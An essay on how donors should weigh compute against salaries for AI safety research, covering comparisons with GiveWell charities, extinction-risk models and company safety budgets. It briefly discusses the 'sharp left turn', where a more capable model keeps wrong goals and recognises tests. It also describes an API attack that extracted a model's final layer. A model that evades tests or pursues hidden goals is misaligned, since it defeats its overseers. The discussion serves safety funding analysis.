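Some researchers achieve far more in a year than others. Hassan cites a study of Norwegian universities in which the more productive half of the researchers wrote almost 85% of the publications. *Microdooms* assumes an even more unequal field, where 10% of the people have 90% of the impact. Under that assumption, the median person averts 31 microdooms and someone at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is 286, so more than 90% of people fall below it.

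With differences this large, the value of compute depends heavily on who gets it. On these figures, raising the output of the person at the 90th percentile by 12% does as much good as adding a median researcher. A funder can also look at what an existing researcher has done with previous experiments, but must mostly guess how productive a new hire will be. Luke Muehlhauser, quoted by 80,000 Hours, said of Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of research analysts that even after a demanding application process, it usually took about two months of working with candidates to judge whether they suited the job.

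This doesn't always favour compute, because a few hires turn out to be exceptional. If nine out of ten hires have a q of 0.3 and the tenth has a q of 7, the average is close to 1. A funder who can afford many hires should use the average, but a small team that can afford only one may reasonably worry that its hire will probably have a q of 0.3.

One more researcher also tends to add less than the average researcher already in the field. *Microdooms* credits the 350 people it assumes were working on AI safety with 286 microdooms each, but an additional person with only 49. In its model, an additional person's effect is inversely proportional to the size of the field, so it would be about 16 microdooms with the 1,100 people in Hassan's estimate. A funder who values a hire at the field's average will therefore overpay.

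A researcher-year is worth little if the researcher can't run the experiments they were hired to do. Hao and colleagues surveyed first authors of papers on foundation models and found that a typical project had four contributors and took 123 days. Running four H100s for all that time at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $32,000. If everyone worked full time, the project took 1.35 researcher-years, which comes to about $24,000 of compute per researcher-year. The true figure may be higher, because contributors often have other projects, and 46% of the authors whose GPU counts could be compared said they used more GPUs than their paper showed.

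The Cobb-Douglas formula roughly indicates what a team like this should buy next. The table assumes γ = 0.3 and a full cost of $250,000, as in the million-dollar example.

| Compute per researcher now | Gain in output from another $50,000 each |
|---|---|
| $25,000 | 39% |
| $50,000 | 23% |
| $100,000 | 13% |
| $200,000 | 7% |

Spending the same money on hires would raise output by about 14% in every row. The gain is less than 20%, even if the new hires are as able as the existing staff, because everyone shares the same compute. So the team with $25,000 per researcher should buy compute before it hires anyone, the team with $200,000 should hire, and for the team with $100,000 the choice hardly matters.

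If compute and people are only productive in fixed proportions, extra compute should be compared with the full cost of a new hire, including the compute they need. A researcher who costs $250,000 and needs $100,000 of compute costs $350,000 in total, which lowers the threshold for $50,000 of compute from 20% to 14%.

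## How does a compute grant compare with GiveWell's top charities?

To decide whether to fund research at all, which the break-even test doesn't cover, a donor has to measure research and malaria nets in the same unit. The simplest is the expected number of lives saved among people alive today. GiveWell publishes detailed estimates for nets. Nobody can count the lives that research saves, so the donor has to work out how much a grant would have to lower the chance of extinction to match the same donation to nets.

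### What GiveWell's money buys

Mosquito nets cost the most per life saved among GiveWell's four top programmes. GiveWell's average estimates for the others are $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants, $4,000 for malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements. Costs vary widely between places. In March 2024, GiveWell funded malaria medicine at about $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and at $6,500 in Togo, where treating a child cost twice as much.

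GiveWell's estimates start from the number of deaths a programme prevents. In an example from its *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention*, about 6.7 in every 1,000 children who don't get the medicine die of malaria or associated causes. About 70% of malaria deaths happen in the season when children would take the medicine, which prevents 79% of those deaths. Treating 1,000 children therefore saves about 3.7 lives, at an initial estimated cost of $1,500 per life. GiveWell then adjusts for other benefits, for how well the charity runs the programme and for money that other funders would have provided anyway.

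Some programmes raise incomes instead of saving lives, so GiveWell compares all programmes with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day. Doubling one such person's consumption counts as one unit of value, and the benchmark is about 0.003 units per dollar. GiveWell's funding bar is now six times the benchmark. Preventing a death with malaria medicine counts as 116 units, so a programme with no other benefits would meet the bar if it prevented a death for less than about $6,400 (116/(6 × 0.003)).

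Until this year the bar was eight times the benchmark. GiveWell lowers the bar when it expects to have more money, and *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion. GiveWell's last grant now does less good per dollar, so it is slightly easier for a compute grant to do more good than a donation to GiveWell. This applies even to a donor who picks a particular top charity, since GiveWell can move its own money elsewhere once someone else has filled that charity's funding gap.

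A round figure of $5,000 per life lies between GiveWell's typical average and its bar, so it seems fair for what follows.

### From lives to extinction risk

Let G be the size of a grant, c the cost of saving a life through GiveWell and N the number of people alive, about 8.3 billion. GiveWell could save G/c lives with the money. Lowering the chance of extinction by Δ saves an expected NΔ of the people now alive. The two are equal when

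Δ = G / (cN)

| Grant | Lives saved through GiveWell | Cut in extinction risk needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 of compute | 10 | 1.2 in a billion |
| One researcher-year at $250,000 | 50 | 6 in a billion |
| $1 billion of research | 200,000 | 0.0024 percentage points |

These thresholds are very low because extinction would kill everyone. GiveWell directed more than $1.45 billion to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024 and estimates that the money will save about 340,000 lives. That is a huge achievement, but it amounts to only about 0.004% of the world's 8.3 billion people, so reducing the risk of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation.

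The thresholds still look low for the field as a whole. If each of the 1,100 people in Hassan's estimate of the field met the researcher-year threshold, together they would lower the risk by about 7 in a million each year. If the risk is 1%, that is about 1/1,500 of it.

A careful donor might raise the thresholds a little, because GiveWell's top charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person alive. If a child gains 60 years and the average person would lose 40, the compute grant has to cut the risk by 1.8 in a billion instead of 1.2. This correction is small compared with the uncertainties discussed below.

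Nobody can measure whether a grant meets even a very low threshold. Malaria researchers can give medicine to some children and not to others, then count the deaths, but extinction can happen at most once. If the risk is 1%, an ordinary randomised trial would need about 10¹⁷ Earths in each group to have a good chance of detecting a reduction of 1.2 in a billion. Forecasters can't help much either, since they struggle to agree on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%.

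An evaluator can check steps such as whether the experiment worked and whether an AI company adopted the method, but must then judge how much, if at all, the method lowers the chance of extinction.

### What moves the answer

A donor can at least see which judgements matter most. Let p be the chance that AI causes extinction, d the share of that risk that each doubling of research effort removes, and S the total that the world will spend on safety research before the danger arrives. A small grant G adds G/(S ln 2) doublings, so it lowers the risk by pdG/(S ln 2). The cost per life saved is therefore

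S ln 2 / (Npd)

The table assumes that S is $10 billion, roughly five years of AI safety giving at the 2026 rate.

| Chance of extinction from AI | A doubling removes 0.1% of the risk | A doubling removes 1% | A doubling removes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $840,000 | $84,000 | $17,000 |
| 1% | $84,000 | $8,400 | $1,700 |
| 10% | $8,400 | $840 | $170 |

If the risk is 1%, research beats GiveWell's top charities when a doubling removes more than about 1.7% of that risk. Hassan's figure of 5% is well above that threshold, but it is poorly sourced.

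GiveWell's estimates are uncertain too, and it tells readers not to take them literally. In the malaria example, varying child mortality across its plausible range moves the result from 8 to 25 times the benchmark, a factor of about three. The estimates in the AI table span a factor of about 5,000, and even the highest and lowest are not obviously unreasonable.

The cost per life also rises with the size of the field. If new AI wealth raises S to $50 billion, every figure in the table goes up fivefold. A donor who thinks a doubling removes 1% of a 1% risk would then pay $42,000 per life and should probably fund bednets instead.

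### Jones's estimate of what a country should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much the United States should spend to protect its own citizens. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much a safety measure is worth. American agencies put this value at about $10 million, so sparing one person a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

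In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a sum equal to one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. He then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, in which the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them.

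The baseline seems inconsistent, at least in the March 2025 draft. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, more than two and a half times that value. The model appears to count only one year's cost for ten years of spending.

When the cost is counted in full, the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. Spending 15.8% of GDP makes sense if the risk is 10%, and spending nothing is best if the risk is below about 2.4%. This weakens the claim that a 1% risk is enough, but it doesn't defeat the argument. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the best level of spending in the corrected model is still about 8% of GDP a year.

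Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, used Jones's results to argue that spending should rise more than a thousandfold (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). A commenter called Midtermist12 raised a different objection, which matters more to donors. GiveWell's charities save lives for around $5,000 each, 2,000 times less than the $10 million at which the model values a life. At GiveWell's price, sparing a person a 1% chance of death is worth $50.

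Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones is addressing governments, which routinely value their own citizens' lives at millions of dollars. This seems right, so a donor who could fund nets instead shouldn't use Jones's figure. But a donor also has no reason to count only Americans. At $5,000 per life, removing a 1% risk would be worth $50 per person, or about $415 billion for 8.3 billion people, which is far more than anyone is spending. GiveWell, which expects to grant about $1 billion this year, couldn't save lives for $5,000 each on that scale.

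So even at a lower price per life, a lot of safety spending would still be justified, provided that it works. Neither Jones nor his critics have much evidence on how much risk a dollar of spending removes.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

The calculations so far leave out future generations. With the 90 billion people in Hassan's model at stake, the threshold for $50,000 of compute falls from 1.2 in a billion to about 0.1 in a billion. Other estimates of the future population are vastly larger.

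Rethink Priorities has built a model that scores charitable funds under different moral views. In *How the Donor Compass model works*, it gives an example in which only humans count, and effects more than 500 years away get a tenth of the weight of effects today. In this example, GiveWell scores about 20,000. A fund for reducing AI risk scores about 10³⁰, because preventing extinction preserves something like 10³² years of human life.

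At that scale the discount hardly matters. The donor would have to cut the weight on the distant future from a tenth to about 2 in 10²⁷ to bring the AI fund down to GiveWell's score. A weight of exactly zero removes the astronomical part of the score. A donor's answer can therefore depend almost entirely on whether that weight is zero or tiny, which is a good reason to distrust the answer.

When a reader asked about this, Rethink Priorities agreed that the setting has a large effect. Its recommendations combine 14 worldviews, some of which ignore the far future, so that the whole budget doesn't depend on one enormous number.

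### Thorstad's case against astronomical values

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the enormous estimates rest on a mistake about what happens after the danger passes. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) shows that in a simple model, the current level of risk doesn't affect the value of reducing it. People who think extinction is likely this century usually take this as a reason to value risk reduction more.

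Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v and that each one carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose that a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Surviving it is worth v/r in total, including all the centuries after it, so the gain is

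fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out of the project's value, because a higher r means that the project removes more risk, but also that humanity probably won't last long afterwards. Even a project that made this century perfectly safe would be worth only one extra century.

Reducing existential risk has astronomical value only if risk is high now and then falls to almost nothing for a very long time. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks the arguments for it are weak. People who accept it often reply that AI is a special case, because a civilisation that survives the arrival of advanced AI could use it to prevent later disasters. That is possible, but it adds another uncertain step to the theory of change.

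In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad finds related errors in published estimates of the value of reducing risk. One is to treat a cut in the risk over all of future history as a modest achievement. Even a one-in-a-million chance of humanity surviving another billion years requires an average risk per century of no more than about 1.4 in a million. Other estimates ignore the background risk from everything else that might kill us, or assume the population will grow until it fills the available space.

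A common reply to Thorstad is that nobody can rule out a long, safe future, and that even a small chance of one is enough to give existential risk work a high expected value. In an earlier version of Rethink Priorities' model, from 2023, allowing for rapid expansion into space gave this work an extremely high expected value, almost regardless of how unlikely the expansion was. Whether this answers Thorstad depends on whether a donor is willing to act on very small chances of very large rewards.

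Thorstad's argument is a much weaker objection to the comparison that counts only people alive today, because those people gain from surviving this century whatever happens in the next one. A donor can accept his argument and still think that $50,000 of compute cuts the risk by more than 1.2 in a billion.

Laura Duffy (2023) tested a middle position for Rethink Priorities, counting everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years and nobody after that. She found that a project that lowers the risk by 1.5 basis points (0.015 percentage points) per $1 billion would be ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets. Break-even is therefore about 0.15 basis points per $1 billion, not far below the 0.24 in the table for people alive today, and it is lower partly because she counts more people.

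### Very small chances

Some donors dislike spending $50,000 for a 1.2-in-a-billion chance of making a difference. If they ignore all chances below one in a million, they will reject the grant even if success would save everyone.

Under this rule, a donor would have to reject each such grant separately but might accept 20,000 of them as a package. If each were just good enough to match GiveWell, together they would cost $1 billion and lower the risk by about 1 in 41,000. It seems more sensible to ask whether the whole programme has a reasonable chance of doing good and then whether the grant adds to it.

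The worry still applies to the programme as a whole, though, because 1 in 41,000 is a low probability. By contrast, although a single $6 malaria net has only about a 1 in 900 chance of saving a life, someone who buys 100,000 of them can be almost certain of saving many people.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* tries to quantify this preference using a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a gamble that might save 1,000. Someone who maximises expected lives saved will gamble if the chance of success is above 1%. In one of the models, someone who insists on at least a 3% chance would fund none of the existential risk projects in the study.

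### The chance of doing harm

A grant can also raise the risk, for instance if a safety experiment helps companies build dangerous systems sooner, as Dickens fears. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then a tenth of its benefit when it succeeds. To match GiveWell's top charities, $50,000 of compute would have to lower the risk by 12 in a billion when it helped.

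The 2023 Rethink Priorities model included the possibility of harm. Its default settings gave a large AI project a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If the project did have an effect, there was a 30% chance of harm, but the harm would be only 30% as large as the possible benefit. On those settings, the harm cancels about 13% of the expected benefit, which is too little to matter much to someone who cares only about expected value.

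The averages are hard to estimate, however. When the model allowed for a long future, 150,000 simulations weren't enough to show whether a project did good or harm on average. The result switched between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilized only after billions of simulations.

The 2026 version gives a more worrying result for AI. One sceptical setting gives progressively less weight to the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes, down to zero for the very best. GiveWell's score falls only from 20,024 to 19,796, but the AI fund's score falls from 1.1 × 10³⁰ to −2.7 × 10³¹, making the fund look much worse than doing nothing. The fund's average is positive without this adjustment because a few extremely good outcomes slightly outweigh a large expected harm.

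A donor who averages the two scores gets a negative total for the AI fund even if the sceptical score has a weight of only 4%. But dependence on the distant future, which makes the positive score suspicious, also inflates the negative one. The safest conclusion is that the model can't show whether the average grant from this fund is good or bad.

Duffy's results are more useful for choosing between projects, because she varied the chance of harm. In each of the three scenarios below, a project that goes well lowers the risk by 0.5 to 5 basis points per $1 billion. The last column is for a donor who is mildly averse to making no difference or causing harm. Values are in years of healthy life per $1,000.

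| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Average value | Value to a mildly averse donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 13 | Worse than nothing |
| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 88 | Worse than nothing |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 188 | About 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | – | – | 19 | About 20 |

Even the safest of these projects falls from ten times the value of bed nets to a tenth under this measure, in which a project is credited only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If projects are instead credited for lowering the chance of a catastrophe, the same project remains about eight times as good as nets. The second measure seems fairer, since we don't usually call a smoke alarm worthless just because the house never caught fire.

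A low chance of backfiring matters a lot on either measure. If one experiment only tests whether a safety method fails and another also makes the model more useful, a funder might reasonably prefer the first, even if the second looks slightly better on average.

### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public estimates of how much various AI safety organisations would reduce the risk with $10 million. Dickens answered that nobody could produce such estimates with anything close to GiveWell's rigour, because an evaluator would have to make up the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would greatly change the results. He still thought more people should try. The forecaster Nuño Sempere had published some rough models in 2021.

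Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before she moved to AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that estimates would go out of date too quickly. She believed that one malaria study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. A line of AI research can come into fashion and go out in less time. She also suspected that few small and medium-sized donors would change their giving in response to the estimates.

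There are social obstacles too. Austin Chen of Manifund observed that AI safety is a close-knit field, where publishing criticism of people one knows takes a thick skin. Large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, since they will get their money either way. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, does use cost-effectiveness estimates.

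Manifund has since published such an analysis for YouTube channels about AI safety. Counting a video's viewers is much easier than estimating how many people an interpretability experiment will save.

The safety researcher Neel Nanda suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would do under a stated set of assumptions, which seems the most promising approach. An evaluator could assume, say, a 5% risk that comes mainly from models deceiving their overseers, then rank projects that study deception. Donors who disagreed with those assumptions would know to disregard the ranking.

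### Which alternative should a funder use?

Most funders avoid the problem by comparing one safety grant with another. Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2025 effective altruists devoted only 2% of their prioritization effort to comparing specific projects across causes, and the rest to comparing whole causes or choosing projects within a single cause.

It is sensible for a grantmaker with a fixed AI safety budget to compare a compute grant with other safety grants instead of with GiveWell's top charities. If they turn down a $50,000 request for compute, the money will go to the best safety proposal they haven't yet funded, not to bed nets. When two grants aim to reduce the same risk, estimates of their value also share the most uncertain numbers, such as the size of the risk and of the future population, and these cancel as they do in the break-even test.

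If a grantmaker compares safety grants only with each other, a weak grant can look good beside weaker ones. If the safety budget grows faster than the supply of good projects, the next-best grant gets steadily worse, and the grantmaker can't tell from this comparison when to stop. Someone higher up has to compare the last safety grant with the best use of the money elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving expected its 2026 funding to bring GiveWell's marginal cost-effectiveness roughly into line with its own funding bar, so that the last dollar given to GiveWell would do about as much good as the last dollar spent elsewhere. Making the same comparison for AI safety would mean choosing one estimate from a table where the cost per life ranges from $170 to $840,000. A funder can't avoid that choice entirely, because any division of money between AI and global health implies one.

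An individual donor, for whom GiveWell is a real alternative, should also consider what other funders will do. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for the compute anyway, the donation in effect pays for whatever Coefficient Giving funds next.

### The same test for salaries

To match GiveWell's top charities at $5,000 per life saved, each dollar has to lower existential risk by about 2.4 in 100 trillion, whether it pays for 20 minutes on a GPU or about 30 seconds of a researcher's time.

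The comparison can still help a funder decide whether to pay for compute if the funder has a view on how good the research is. Suppose a researcher without extra compute costs $250,000 and does as much good as the same money spent on nets. Adding $50,000 of compute then beats spending that $50,000 on nets if it raises the researcher's output by more than 20%. It needs the same gain to beat hiring an equally productive colleague.

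If the research is ten times as good as bednets, the compute only has to raise research output by 2% to beat bednets. It still has to raise output by 20% to beat hiring another researcher, so comparing it with GiveWell's top charities is far too easy a test for a funder who could hire one.

If the research does only half as much good per dollar as nets, compute for a researcher whose salary is already paid has to raise their output by 40% to be worth buying. If the funder also pays the salary, the compute has to raise output by 140% for the combined spending to do as much good as the same amount spent on nets.

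## Should donors pay for experiments that AI companies could run or supply?

A donor who pays $50,000 for an experiment achieves very little if an AI company would have run the same one a month later. The comparisons with new hires and malaria nets both assumed that the research wouldn't happen without the donor. Critics of compute-heavy grants doubt that assumption, because AI companies have much bigger budgets than donors. They also doubt that experiments on today's models can show how more capable ones will behave.

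### What companies spend on safety compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 equalled about 1.7 million H100s. Roughly half went to research and training, and the rest ran models for customers. According to Clawdbytes (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Companies publish little about how much of their compute goes to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* covers only one week, July 13–20, 2026, and the 6% figure depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its compute allocation, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

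If OpenAI again uses half of its compute for research in 2026, and the same 6% of that half for safety, it will spend $1.5 billion on safety compute, which would match a donor's $50,000 every 18 minutes. Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1 billion this year for AI work of all kinds.

But a large budget doesn't mean a company will run any particular experiment. In March 2026, Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A company with plenty of chips and few safety researchers will leave many good experiments undone.

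Let a be the chance that a company would run the same experiment about as soon. Let s be the share of the experiment's value that the world would get if it did, which is below 1 if the company keeps the result to itself. The donor then adds a fraction

1 − as

of the experiment's value. For a test of a standard way to make models refuse harmful requests, a might be 0.8. If the company would publish the result and act on it, s is 1 and the donor adds only a fifth of the value. If half the value would stay inside the company, the donor adds 60%. For a test of whether a company's own safety claims hold up, a might be 0.1, so the donor adds at least 90%.

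This discount applies to the salaries as well as the compute, so the risk of duplication is a reason to choose a different experiment.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Donors can't assume a company will pay for safety research just because it has promised to. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build a roughly human-level AI researcher and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work on alignment.

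Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by the *New Yorker*, puts the team's share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

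The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

The choice of reading makes a big difference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023. Renting a fifth of that number at $2.74 an hour would cost about $495 million a year, while 5% would cost $124 million. Even the larger amount would have been only about 1.2% of OpenAI's compute by 2025, because the pledge covered just what the company had secured by July 2023. (These figures are too low if "secured" included chips that hadn't yet arrived.)

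OpenAI uses a lot of compute for safety when its own operations require it. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated systems that watch its models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. These systems use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model rather than training it) they monitor. A donor will probably add little by paying for work that companies need to train or sell their next model.

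Company budgets are so large that donors might do more good by trying to influence them than by paying for experiments. One percent of a $25 billion annual research budget is $250 million. A $1 million campaign with a 1% chance of moving that much to safety compute for one year would produce an expected $2.5 million of safety compute, provided the company did not just relabel existing work.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety before their models reach a set score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The current score of GPT-6 Astra is 169. The figure of 25% comes partly from the share of construction costs that nuclear plants devote to safety. That is a loose analogy, since engineers know how to build a containment vessel and nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.

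*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* attempts to model the benefit of giving safety research more compute. In one scenario, developing AI at full speed has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 14%. The model assumes that safety research reliably makes later systems less dangerous, which sceptics of experiments dispute.

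### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI coined the term "sharp left turn" in 2022. Human evolution illustrates the idea. Natural selection favoured intelligence because it helped people leave more descendants. That intelligence also let people build bridges, develop vaccines and travel to space, but their desire for descendants didn't grow to match, and many now use contraception.

An AI might go through something similar. Good reasoning works in every domain, and mistakes lead to failures that help correct them. If an engineer is wrong about the strength of steel, the bridge falls down. Nothing comparable corrects an agent's goals, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal very competently. So a model might become more capable without continuing to behave well. It might also become able to recognise tests or find harmful options that weaker models never considered.

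If this happens, a method can pass every test on today's models and fail on the first dangerous one. Suppose a researcher thinks a safety method has a 50% chance of working on much more capable models, and suppose a method that will work on those models has a 90% chance of passing today's test. The table shows how much the researcher learns from the test, depending on how often methods that will fail on those models also pass it.

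| Chance that a doomed method passes today | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the sceptic's view, in which the experiment is worthless whatever its result. The middle row seems more plausible for many experiments. In that case, a pass is only mildly reassuring, but a failure is quite informative, since a method that can't control a weak model is unlikely to control a strong one. A donor who takes the sharp left turn seriously but isn't certain of it should therefore prefer experiments that try to break safety methods.

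In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested models and safeguards in smaller runs. This can work if behaviour changes gradually enough that testing each model helps predict how the next will behave. If a large change comes all at once, the last round of tests may give no warning.

The sharp left turn argument is in tension with the argument that companies already run enough experiments. If experiments can't solve the problem, no number of company experiments will solve it, and theory is more neglected than company budgets suggest. A donor can reasonably use both arguments to reject an experiment, but only the sharp left turn gives a reason to expect theory to do better.

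### What outside researchers can add

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI argues that companies are uniquely placed to do work that needs their strongest models and a lot of compute. It thinks outsiders are useful for conceptual and exploratory work, and for ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

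A company has an obvious interest in this division of labour, because it leaves the company to run most of the tests on its own models. But it is probably right that its advantage is largest in computing power, since a donor can't outspend OpenAI on chips. A university mathematician can still have an idea that nobody at OpenAI has had.

Outsiders are also freer to publish bad news. Kahn reports that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork. Even without such agreements, an employee who finds that a flagship safety method doesn't work needs the employer's permission to publish.

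Checking a company's safeguards can be cheap, as the Llama 2 experiment showed, and companies sometimes act on the results. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that anyone could recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending ordinary queries through the company's API. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Many of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so the result wasn't a clear success for philanthropy, but most universities could have paid for the same queries. The security flaw was also fairly simple to fix, and a company may respond quite differently to evidence that it should delay a model.

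Many researchers outside AI companies want to work on alignment. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The 60 winners include economists who study how to design rules for AI systems and physicists who want to make training more predictable. AI companies may well do some of this research, but a project on the economics of information is less likely to duplicate their work than another test of whether models refuse requests.

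Researchers outside the companies can help one another by publishing their code, data and trained tools. If one group's shared work saves ten other groups $20,000 each in compute, it saves $200,000 in total. A company can share its methods too, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope, but a donor can make sharing a condition of the grant.

### Does the research speed up AI?

Dickens's worry that safety research speeds up AI also matters in economic models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that, in the rules tested, committing a fixed share of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside unless the research also advances capabilities.

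A project that speeds up AI does so through its result, which compute and salaries both helped to produce, so it makes no difference which of the two the harm came from. But the choice between them can change which projects happen, because more compute tends to mean more experiments and less theory.

Suppose, in the break-even test, that experiments do 0.4 units of harm by speeding up AI for each unit of good, while theory does 0.1. A new theorist who raises a team's output by 20% then adds a net 18%. Extra compute for experiments would have to raise output by 30% to do as much net good, because only 60% of the gain remains after subtracting the harm.

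It isn't obvious that funding compute is more dangerous than funding salaries. Chip time gets used up, but researchers keep their skills after a grant ends and may take them to a company that is racing to build more powerful AI. Anthropic, for example, offers permanent jobs to many of its safety fellows. Some of those who accept will make its models safer, and some will probably help make them more powerful.

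Money that donors spend on tokens also becomes revenue for the companies whose models the researchers study. A $50,000 bill is one millionth of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Even $200 million of tokens would be only 0.4% of it, and the company would have to spend part of that money running the models. A donor who objects in principle to funding these companies can pay for experiments on open-weight models with rented chips, though this won't help researchers who need to test the strongest closed models.

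### In-kind compute

Companies can also donate in-kind compute, meaning credits or machine time instead of money. For example, Thinking Machines Lab gives fine-tuning credits, and AI companies give researchers free API credits.

The largest recent offer comes from Nvidia. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company will provide $50 million of compute a year for five years through British cloud companies that use its chips. Most of it is for the wider UK safety community, with a portion for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College. As of mid-October, Nvidia had not chosen the providers or settled the commercial terms.

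Researchers can't tell from Nvidia's $250 million valuation how much compute they will get. At the October transaction price of $2.74 an hour, $50 million would rent about 2,080 H100s for a year, compared with about 1,620 at the median posted price of $3.53. If Nvidia uses posted prices and researchers could have paid the lower one, each dollar of the stated value is worth 78 cents to them. If a quarter of the machine time also goes unused, it is worth 58 cents.

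At its launch, the Alignment Project offered grants of up to $1.3 million per project along with compute, and was looking for supporters who could contribute cloud resources, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025). That seems better than offering compute alone, because a professor who wins free compute may still have nobody to use it.

### When is a donated dollar worth a dollar?

Even if credits are fairly priced and never expire, a team can't pay salaries with them. Whether this matters depends on how much compute the team would have bought anyway. The team in the earlier example has $1 million in cash and a γ of 0.3, so it would normally spend $300,000 on compute. If it receives $200,000 in credits, it has $1.2 million in total and would want to spend 30% of that, or $360,000, on compute. It would use the credits, add $160,000 in cash and spend the remaining $840,000 on people.

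$200,000 of credits lets the team spend $140,000 more on salaries and $60,000 more on compute, just as $200,000 in cash would. This remains true until the credits reach about $430,000. Beyond that, the team has already moved all of its cash into salaries, so more credits only add compute.

| Credits | Equivalent in cash | Value of the last dollar of credits |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $1.00 |
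| $600,000 | $580,000 | $0.79 |
| $1 million | $842,000 | $0.55 |
| $2 million | $1.27 million | $0.34 |

The average value falls slowly, so a team should nearly always accept free compute that it can use. But the last column matters to a donor who could give money instead. If the donor buys this team a second million dollars of credits, each dollar buys something worth between 34 and 55 cents.

Donated compute could be worth more to a team than the money spent on it in two cases. First, a donor who rents chips on a long contract can keep them busy by sharing them among several teams. At January 2026 prices, such a donor would have got about 46% more chip time per dollar than teams renting on demand. Second, a team may be unable to buy the compute at any price during a shortage or when a company restricts access to a model.

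Other funders should respond to large gifts of compute by paying for more people. With a γ of 0.3, the best match for Nvidia's $50 million a year would be about $117 million of spending on research staff, or 467 people at $250,000 each. Universities and the government already pay many British researchers, so donors wouldn't have to provide the whole sum. Still, the Alignment Project's total funding is £27 million (about $36 million), for researchers in many countries. Once the Nvidia machines are available, donors in Britain who now buy compute could probably do more good by paying salaries.

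### What free compute does to independence

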